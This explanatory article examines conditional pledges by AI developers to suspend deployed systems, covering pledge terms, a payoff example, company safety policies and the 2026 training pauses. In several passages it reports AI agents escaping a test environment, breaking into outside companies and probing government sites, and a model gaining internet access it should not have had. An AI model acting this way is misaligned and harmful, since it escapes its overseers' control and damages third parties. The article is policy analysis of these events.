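# Conditional and reciprocal commitments to suspend deployed AI systems

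## What a pledge to switch off AI if rivals do contains

A conditional suspension pledge is a promise by a company or government to switch off AI systems that people already use if named rivals switch off theirs. The pledge is conditional because a developer that turns off a dangerous product alone loses customers to rivals that keep theirs running, and if the rivals' products carry the same danger, much of the danger remains.

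In 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers began to argue in public for slowing down, but most of what they proposed concerns models still to be built. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the proposal "pacing", which means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development or existing services. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A promise to pace does not include a promise to switch off a system that customers depend on, which is a separate step with its own drawbacks.

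### What counts as switching off

A deployed system is an AI system already in use by customers, by a government, or inside the company that built it. Drafters can easily leave out internal use. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a law on developers of the largest models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and covers a developer's internal use under separate duties. A pledge that used this definition would end public access to a model but allow the developer's own engineers to keep using it.

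A developer's own engineers may be the most valuable users of its model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, taken before the company announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but even half of it would be a large benefit to leave outside a suspension. A pledge could cover internal use by borrowing a wider term from European law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines "putting into service" to include a provider's own use.

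Suspension means stopping a deployed system for a time, with the possibility of restarting it. Rollback means replacing it with an earlier, less capable version, so customers keep a service but lose the newer version's improvements. Pausing training halts work on an unfinished model, and delaying a release keeps a finished model from customers. A company can do both of these and still sell its current product without interruption.

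The best-known halts of 2026 paused training rather than deployed systems, so they are not suspensions in the sense used here. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a training delay at Anthropic.

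A developer can also restrict a deployed model without suspending it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, sorts the available measures into five kinds: barring particular users, limiting how often anyone may use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, finds that automated agents are using the new allowance to destabilise a small country's government, and restores the old limit for several months. The same model stays in use throughout, so this is neither a suspension nor a rollback. A pledge has to state whether lowering a usage limit in this way satisfies it, because a party under commercial pressure will argue that it does.

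Even careful proposals can overlook AI systems already in use. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds dangerous abilities in a model. They listed four things to pause: development, deployment, access to similar models that customers already use, and related research. Only the restriction on access clearly applies to other models in use, but their summary of the scheme's variants lists the other three and omits access.

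### The seven parts

To be binding, a pledge must specify its parties, its trigger, the systems it covers, the reciprocity condition, how compliance will be checked, the exemptions and the condition for resuming operation.

Drafters can name the parties too narrowly. A large developer is usually a group of companies, and a promise by one may not bind the others. To deal with the same problem when measuring a developer's size, California's law counts the revenue of every affiliate under common control. The parties can also be individuals. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, is a draft pledge for employees, who would promise to stop working on making models more capable. Systems already running would stay on.

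The trigger is the event or finding that calls for suspension, and the trigger holder is the person or body with authority to declare that it has occurred. For Alaga and Schuett, the trigger is a failed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They admit that the threshold for failure is among the hardest things to set. It should be high because a pause is so intrusive, but if it is too high, a dangerous model gets through. A drafter who prefers events to test scores could use California's list of "critical safety incidents", but that list is meant for reporting and suits suspension poorly, since three of its four entries require harm that has already happened. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it could have met at most the fourth entry, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The trigger holder could be the developer, a shared auditor,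 an industry body or a regulator.

A pledge must specify which systems it covers, and European law draws a useful distinction between "withdrawal" and "recall". Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that promised only withdrawal could stop new sales and leave every existing customer's system running. Recall is much closer to suspension, although its definition refers to systems "made available to deployers" and so does not clearly cover a provider's own use. The pledge must also say whether it covers a product or the model underneath it, because other firms build their own products on the same model and a promise about one chat application would not affect theirs. The pledge also assumes that the developer controls access. O'Brien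 and colleagues set aside models that anyone can download, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on them.

The reciprocity condition specifies who else must stop, and how much, before the pledge binds. The employees' proposal has the clearest version. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* makes each signature binding only once at least N employees from each frontier lab have signed, and then for at least K months, so anyone can check the condition by counting signatures. Anthropic's condition is less definite. The company said it would expect to slow or pause development if "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same, which Lawfare reasonably read as readiness to halt work on its most lucrative products. Because the statement doesn't name those developers, a single newcomer arguably "near the frontier" could leave the condition unmet. A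 working clause also has to state whether a rival's rollback counts as equivalent to a suspension. It needs a common date as well, because if each side promises to stop only once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises and never suspend their systems.

The verification terms of a pledge cover who may inspect, what they may inspect, and how soon the other parties learn the results. For pacing AI development, Amodei prefers a team of outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company. Under a suspension pledge, the same evaluators could confirm that a system is off.

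Exemptions are the uses that may continue. In the case of the restored request limit, O'Brien and colleagues exempted customers whom the company had approved beforehand as safety-critical, such as emergency services and energy firms. The timing of approval matters because the extent of the exemptions is known in advance only if the list is closed before the trigger and no party can extend it during the suspension.

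The last part of the pledge is the resumption condition, which states what must be true before a suspended system may restart. It can be a fixed period, such as the K months in the employees' pledge, or a test. Alaga and Schuett favour a test and suggest a higher threshold for restarting than for stopping, with more varied and demanding evaluations. They also expect that, unless a rule or promise prevents it, the other developers will want to resume before the one whose model prompted the suspension.

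### How one loose word frees a party

Two firms could sign the following pledge: "If either firm's model shows dangerous capabilities in the agreed tests, that firm will suspend the model, and both firms will suspend all similar models, until the auditor confirms that the danger has passed." The pledge has parties, a trigger and an outside auditor to decide when the models can restart. Its weakness is that "similar" doesn't specify clearly which other models it covers.

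Suppose companies A and B have each pledged to switch off any AI system similar to one the other suspends. A's system fails a test for breaking into computer networks, and A switches it off. B's system would get a similar result on the same test, but it has a different design and was trained on different data. B announces that it has reviewed its products and found none similar to A's. A starts to lose customers, but it cannot accuse B of failing to reciprocate, because the wording of the pledge did not require B to suspend anything.

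Alaga and Schuett leave the same gap. They use the same word, suggest architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity, and leave the choice to further research. B might well be right on the first three. The word "slow" is also unclear. After the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) wondered in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* whether they agreed on what it meant.

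A and B could repair their text by dropping the comparison between models. Each would instead suspend every system, sold or in-house, that scores above a stated mark on the same test, run by the auditor. Any dispute would then be about the test, which leaves B less room to avoid a suspension. However, a developer that knows the mark can still shape a model, deliberately or not, to score just below it.

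### Two firms and a suspect system

A simple example shows why B would want to escape the pledge. Suppose A and B each earn 10 a month from a suspect system, and each running system costs each firm 6 a month in expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent monthly chance of an accident that costs each firm 600 comes to 6. If one firm stops alone, it gives up its 10, and a further 3 in custom moves to the other firm because clients who wanted everything from one supplier take their remaining business there. Such a shift of users and activity to systems outside a suspension is called leakage.

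When both firms run their systems, each earns 10 and suffers 6 in harm from each system, for a total of 10 − 6 − 6 = −2. When both stop, each gets 0. If only one stops, the firm still running earns 10 + 3 and suffers 6 from its own system, for a total of 7. The firm that stopped earns nothing, loses 3 and still suffers 6 from its rival's system, for a total of −9.

| | B runs | B stops |
|---|---|---|
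| **A runs** | A −2, B −2 | A 7, B −9 |
| **A stops** | A −9, B 7 | A 0, B 0 |

If B is running, A gets −2 by running and −9 by stopping. If B has stopped, A gets 7 by running and 0 by stopping. Running is better for A by 7 in either case, and the same is true for B, so both run and each loses 2 a month. Each would gain 2 if both stopped, but either could then go from 0 to 7 by quietly switching back on, which would drop the firm that kept its word to −9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI labs in July 2026, though about the pace of development rather than systems in use.

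The same trap arises whenever each running system costs each firm between 5 and 13, not only at 6. Below 5, both firms would do better running than stopping, so there would be nothing to agree on. Above 13, each would stop without waiting for the other. Part of the disagreement over joint suspension is therefore about where a given system falls on this scale.

The table includes only harm to the two firms. If the public bore most of the damage and each firm bore only 2 per system, each firm would get 6 a month with both systems running, and neither would have a commercial reason to sign.

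Every pledge of this kind depends on seeing whether the rival has stopped. If A promises to stop when B stops but cannot observe B, A must either stop without knowing or never stop. For each month in which B secretly runs while A is off, A's payoff is 7 lower than if both had kept running, and it takes three and a half months of honest joint suspension, at a gain of 2 a month, to make up that loss. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A public service is easier to monitor than a training run because its customers notice when it shuts down, but they cannot tell whether B's own engineers are still using the model.

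## The case for stopping only if rivals stop

Companies that favour conditional stopping argue mainly from public safety, though they would also lose revenue by stopping alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, gives the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic reasons that the total danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the firm that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the argument relies on a forecast.

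For a system already in use, the argument depends on where its customers would go. Suppose a careful firm's chatbot causes 2 units of expected public harm a month, and a careless rival's product would cause 5 if it served the same people. Switching off the careful chatbot removes 2 units and adds 5 multiplied by the share of customers who move to the rival. Stopping therefore breaks even if 40 per cent move, and makes the public less safe if more do. The break-even share is the careful system's harm divided by the careless one's. If the two systems are equally dangerous, that share is 100 per cent, so stopping doesn't increase harm even if every customer moves to the rival.

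This calculation assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which is roughly true of chatbot misuse but much less true of a model that might escape its developer's control. Such a model could do its damage from inside the company, even with no customers. Each firm also judges for itself whether it is more careful than its rivals. If A and B each believe that the other has worse safeguards, each concludes that stopping would endanger the public, and both keep their systems running.

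Since 2018, developers have made versions of this argument in charters, safety policies and essays. Only one of the company texts discussed below, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, contained a plain promise to withdraw a running model from users. That promise was not conditional on rivals stopping, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

### Promises made before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

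OpenAI's 2018 commitment to help a rival is almost the reverse of a suspension pledge, because OpenAI would stop competing so that the rival could go ahead. OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether the rival deserved its help, and it had no commercial product to switch off at the time.

Altman (2026) published a new list of OpenAI's commitments, *Our principles*, in April 2026. The list contains no duty to stop competing, and Altman did not state whether it replaces the charter. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to a joint pause than the charter was, but Altman does not specify what would trigger it or who would check it. A company could also hold off further work while keeping its existing services running.

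At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The commitments have no reciprocity condition, so each company's promise applies whatever the others do. The companies did not expressly promise to withdraw models already deployed, though a strict reader could argue that a company that keeps offering a model is still deploying it.

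In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied their safety frameworks to rivals' conduct. The April version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI could do so only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announced the change publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind was less specific, warning in the February version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

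Under its clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival behaves badly, whereas a company that makes a conditional pledge has no obligation until its rivals behave well. This makes little difference if everyone can see what the rivals are doing, but if nobody can, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place while the company with the conditional pledge is free to carry on. Anthropic moved from the first arrangement to the second in 2026.

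### Coordinated pausing, step by step

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett had already worked out how a group of developers might stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test a model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer pauses certain work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
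5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Under this order, the developer whose model fails pauses at step 2, before its rivals have heard anything. Until they pause too, it is in the same position as the firm in the earlier example that stopped alone and lost 9 a month. A developer that foresees this has a reason to test late or less rigorously.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the other developers follow. In the voluntary version, only public pressure makes them follow. In the pausing agreement, developers promise one another in advance to pause under stated conditions. In the mutual auditor version, several developers hire the same auditor and agree to all pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the last version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

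The voluntary version hardly counts as a conditional pledge, since a rival that ignored the news would break no promise. The shared auditor best protects a developer whose model fails its evaluation, because one body learns the result and can tell everyone at once. This shortens the gap between that developer's pause and its rivals' pauses, and makes it harder for the developer to hide the result. A legal requirement needs no reciprocity among the companies it covers, but it doesn't bind developers in other countries. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

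The scheme affects other developers' running systems only through its restriction on access, so an agreement based on it would have to explicitly include that restriction.

### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic's original promise to pause did not depend on what anyone else did. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

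Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) shows how this would have worked for a model already in use. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological or nuclear weapon, for instance, needed a package of stronger protections called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not put these in place immediately, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for a risky subject. If those were not enough, it would "de-deploy" the model and roll back to one below the danger threshold. The original could return once the protections were ready.

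In the same promise, Anthropic also said it would pause the training of any model at least as capable as the dangerous one until the company had the matching security. If it could not adequately protect the dangerous model against theft, it would delete the model's parameters. Deletion is harsher than suspension because nobody can restart a deleted model. The rollback probably applied to use by Anthropic's own staff too, since the company's deployment standards covered internal as well as external users. Anthropic expected to need these measures rarely.

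A footnote to Anthropic's promise allowed the company to lower its required protections if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its protections, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case to the US government for regulation. The promise was therefore never wholly unconditional, but it applied in full unless a rival acted dangerously.

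Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, 2026, reversed that default. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and gave the collective-action argument as its reason.

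Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset people who had seen the old policy as a firm commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published on the day of the release, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. The footnote in version 2.1 supports this, but the change was still large. Before February, Anthropic needed a careless rival to justify weaker protections. It no longer needs that justification because it has not promised to meet the industry-wide standard.

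In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought appropriate. This is of little use to a rival deciding whether to stop, because the rival needs to know what Anthropic will do.

### The three scenarios in version 3.4

The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Appendix A lists three scenarios in which the state of the competition changes Anthropic's obligations.

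In the scenario "Anthropic in the lead", the company has developed a "highly capable" model or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it does. This requirement ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

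A different duty applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay as needed until it does.

The weakest duty, "general upleveling", applies when a competitor adopts a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the result, but it does not have to delay anything.

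None of these is a promise to stop if rivals stop. A competitor with good safeguards could keep selling, and Anthropic would have to match its safeguards. If a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful, so the appendix does not require it to delay. This is the case that the collective-action argument is about. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. Leaving out a duty to delay here is at least consistent, because a company that believes stopping alone would let a careless rival set the pace should not promise to do it. But it means that one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic, or any other company that copied the text, from the duty to delay.

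The trigger is also narrow. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power (which accounts for better algorithms) by 9 a year, so doubled progress, two years' worth in one, would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July Anthropic added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not speed up AI research this much would not trigger the duties to delay.

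Anthropic decides for itself when AI has crossed this threshold. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The threshold describes that process, although "drastically" need not mean twice as fast. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement on whether Anthropic has assessed the risks adequately. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must also approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway.

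Measured against the seven parts of a pledge, the older policy is clearer about which systems it covers and when they may restart. The newer one adds a reciprocity condition and more outside review.

| Part of a pledge | Version 2.1 | Version 3.4, duties to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger | A model needs protections that Anthropic cannot supply | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or in the first scenario soon will, and its safety argument or safeguards fall short |
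| Systems covered | The running model, and training of equal or stronger ones | "AI development and deployment", with no mention of withdrawing a running model |
| Reciprocity condition | None, but a careless rival can release Anthropic | A clear lead, or careful competitors |
| Verification | Roughly yearly outside review of procedure | The same, plus outside review of some risk reports |
| Exemptions | None listed | None listed |
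| Resumption condition | The stronger protections are ready | The safety argument is strong enough, the safeguards match competitors', or the lead has gone |

A duty to "delay" deployment most naturally applies to a launch, because a company delays something it has not yet done. If Anthropic discovered a shortfall after launch, it could argue that the appendix did not oblige it to withdraw the model, an argument that version 2.1 did not allow.

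Version 3.4 mentions existing models elsewhere. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of the risk is small, it must publish an analysis that includes the benefits, if any, of continuing to maintain its existing models. This rule would not require Anthropic to switch those models off.

### Proposals to slow down together

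Anthropic came closer to offering to stop if others stop in June 2026, when it said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. But that statement covers development, not products in use, and it is a prediction, not a commitment. Anthropic revised its policy in July, but none of the five changes it listed turned the expectation into a commitment.

The same month, employees of competing companies endorsed the collective-action argument by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual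 actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They promised nothing themselves, but their statement may help a pledge to form. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A developer that would stop if others did will keep going if it thinks it is the only one willing to stop. A public list of signatories from several companies makes that belief harder to hold.

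In September, OpenAI's Altman told staff about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Within days, Anthropic's Amodei published a three-step plan. In the first step, each company would let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks the steps could overlap, and that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be lawful. In November, he also proposed principles for AI legislation.

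Like Anthropic's policy, the plan has the company do alone what would hardly hurt its market position, in this case letting inspectors in, and makes slowing down depend on others. Amodei claims that a coordinated slowdown would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a firm that slows down alone can't expect to keep that advantage.

Amodei also thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument for delaying the next generation of models, but it complicates any plan to switch off the present one. If a suspension covered all internal use, safety researchers would lose the models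 Amodei wants them to study. A pledge based on this reasoning would need an exemption for safety research, and the developer's other engineers would have an obvious incentive to stretch it.

Amodei's forecast of the danger also helps explain why he would leave current services running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little economic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the main threat comes from models that do not exist yet, delaying them addresses it more directly than turning off the ones people use now. The case for suspension is stronger for anyone who thinks present systems are already dangerous enough to warrant it, or could become so while in use.

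Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf also observed that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A joint slowdown can suit a leader because it gives the others less chance to catch up. A joint suspension might not, because the company with the most customers would lose the most revenue. This may be one more reason why company leaders have proposed a joint slowdown but not a joint suspension.

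AI developers have found it easier to support a slowdown than to agree on how to carry it out. In October, Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to slow AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

OpenAI made its most specific offer in November. Pachocki proposed a shared way to measure how capable models are, and on November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built a proposal on it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued labs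 need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin also reported that the proposal includes no one to check that labs obey and no consequence for a lab that does not, and that it sets no first limit, only the criterion that humans must still be able to oversee how the models behave.

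The measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time. At a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be an agreed minimum perplexity. No lab could build a model below that minimum until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

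A lab could respect such a limit and still build a far more capable agent. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can make the model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text.

A further drawback of perplexity for systems already in use is that a model's score on a given text stays the same after launch unless the developer changes the model. A model that met the limit at launch would keep meeting it, especially if the limits only loosened over time. Its abilities in practice can still grow as people find better ways to instruct it and build better tools around it. Anthropic allowed for this in version 2.1 of its policy, which called for a new assessment, even of an existing model, once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. Under a perplexity limit alone, a model could become dangerous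 in this way and its developer would have no duty to switch it off.

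## The case for stopping first

Under most of these proposals, a developer that thinks its system is dangerous may keep running it for as long as its rivals run theirs. Critics of conditional pledges think such a developer should stop anyway. They also suspect that a reciprocity condition is mostly an excuse, because a company that never wanted to stop can blame its rivals for its decision to continue.

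### Three arguments for going first

The moral argument is that responsibility for one's own harm doesn't depend on what others do. A food company that finds contamination in its product recalls it without asking whether competitors will recall theirs. American negligence law has a similar rule. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios either.

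This doesn't answer the worry that customers will move to a more careless rival. Someone who believes in personal responsibility can say that the rival is to blame for any harm that follows, but someone who counts only the total harm won't be persuaded. Both views support stopping when it removes a danger that no rival would recreate, such as a particular model that might escape its developer's control.

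One argument for stopping first is that it shows sincerity. Anyone can publish a statement of concern, but a firm that stops alone takes a large loss, and the loss is larger if it doesn't believe its own warnings. In the earlier example of two firms, a firm that stops alone loses 7 a month. If it privately put the harm from each system at 1 instead of 6, it would lose 12, going from 8 to −4. A lone halt is therefore some evidence that the firm means what it says, provided it really loses something by halting.

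Critics also argue that a company gives up nothing by promising to stop on a condition that is never met. Suppose a company pledges to stop if all five of its rivals stop, and each rival independently has a 70 per cent chance of doing so. The company would have only about a 17 per cent chance of having to stop (0.7⁵), and a smaller chance if it added more rivals to the list. That chance would be higher if one company's pledge made the others more willing to stop, as supporters of such pledges hope. The criticism is also weaker against a pledge that names only a few rivals and sets a condition anyone can check.

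### The quarrel over Anthropic's old promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and critics accused it of making excuses. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made future coordination between labs and governments harder. He feared that rivals' conduct would become a "basically universal excuse" to go ahead with almost any risk.

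The two sides disagree about whether the old promise was ever firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they later wanted to back out. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had only described the conditions, not promised that they would never change.

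The old policy had a clause about careless rivals, but Mowshowitz reads it as an exception for emergencies, which is very different from a promise to hold back only if all relevant developers agree to do the same. That reading fits the text. Anthropic also rewrote the policy in February instead of invoking the clause. In practice, the promise depended less on what rivals did than on whether Anthropic still agreed with it. A reciprocity condition doesn't fix that weakness, because a company can rewrite a conditional promise too.

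Anthropic's Sam Bowman replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. He said the new policy tries to find the firm commitments with the most leverage and is more transparent, with outsiders checking some of the claims. Holden Karnofsky argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that a company knows too little in advance to choose binding commitments wisely.

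Some critics accept much of this. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, and knew of essentially nobody who wanted it to pause just because it had once said it would. Their objection is mainly about trust, which matters to any rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next pledge.

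### OpenAI's halts of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Because internal use counts as deployment, this was a true suspension, though a small one.

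The halt OpenAI announced on August 18 was larger and mostly concerned training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Right after the break-in, it had also stopped running its top models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

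Projects had to meet stricter rules on isolation and monitoring before they could restart. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. On August 18, the largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

OpenAI's customers lost nothing from the pause. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer-facing products continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI thus kept its promise although its main competitors had not announced a halt. It was rewriting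 the framework at the time.

The September halt was broader but shorter. After a model in training gained internet access that it should not have had, OpenAI stopped that run. On September 25 it also paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a finished or partly trained model, so the pause included models that OpenAI's staff were using. The company did not list any product on sale among what it paused. It said work would resume once it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for further gaps. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also expected to have to "hit pause" again.

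OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days later, with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that internal use of the top models had also resumed. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23. A rival that had joined the halt and waited for the announcement would have stayed idle three weeks longer than OpenAI.

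OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough. In a separate pilot review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its main safeguards, but Reuters reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### Did anyone follow?

Anthropic halted some work in the same weeks, but probably not because OpenAI did. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had also halted outside hacking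 tests of unreleased models. Both steps followed incidents involving its own models in July and early August.

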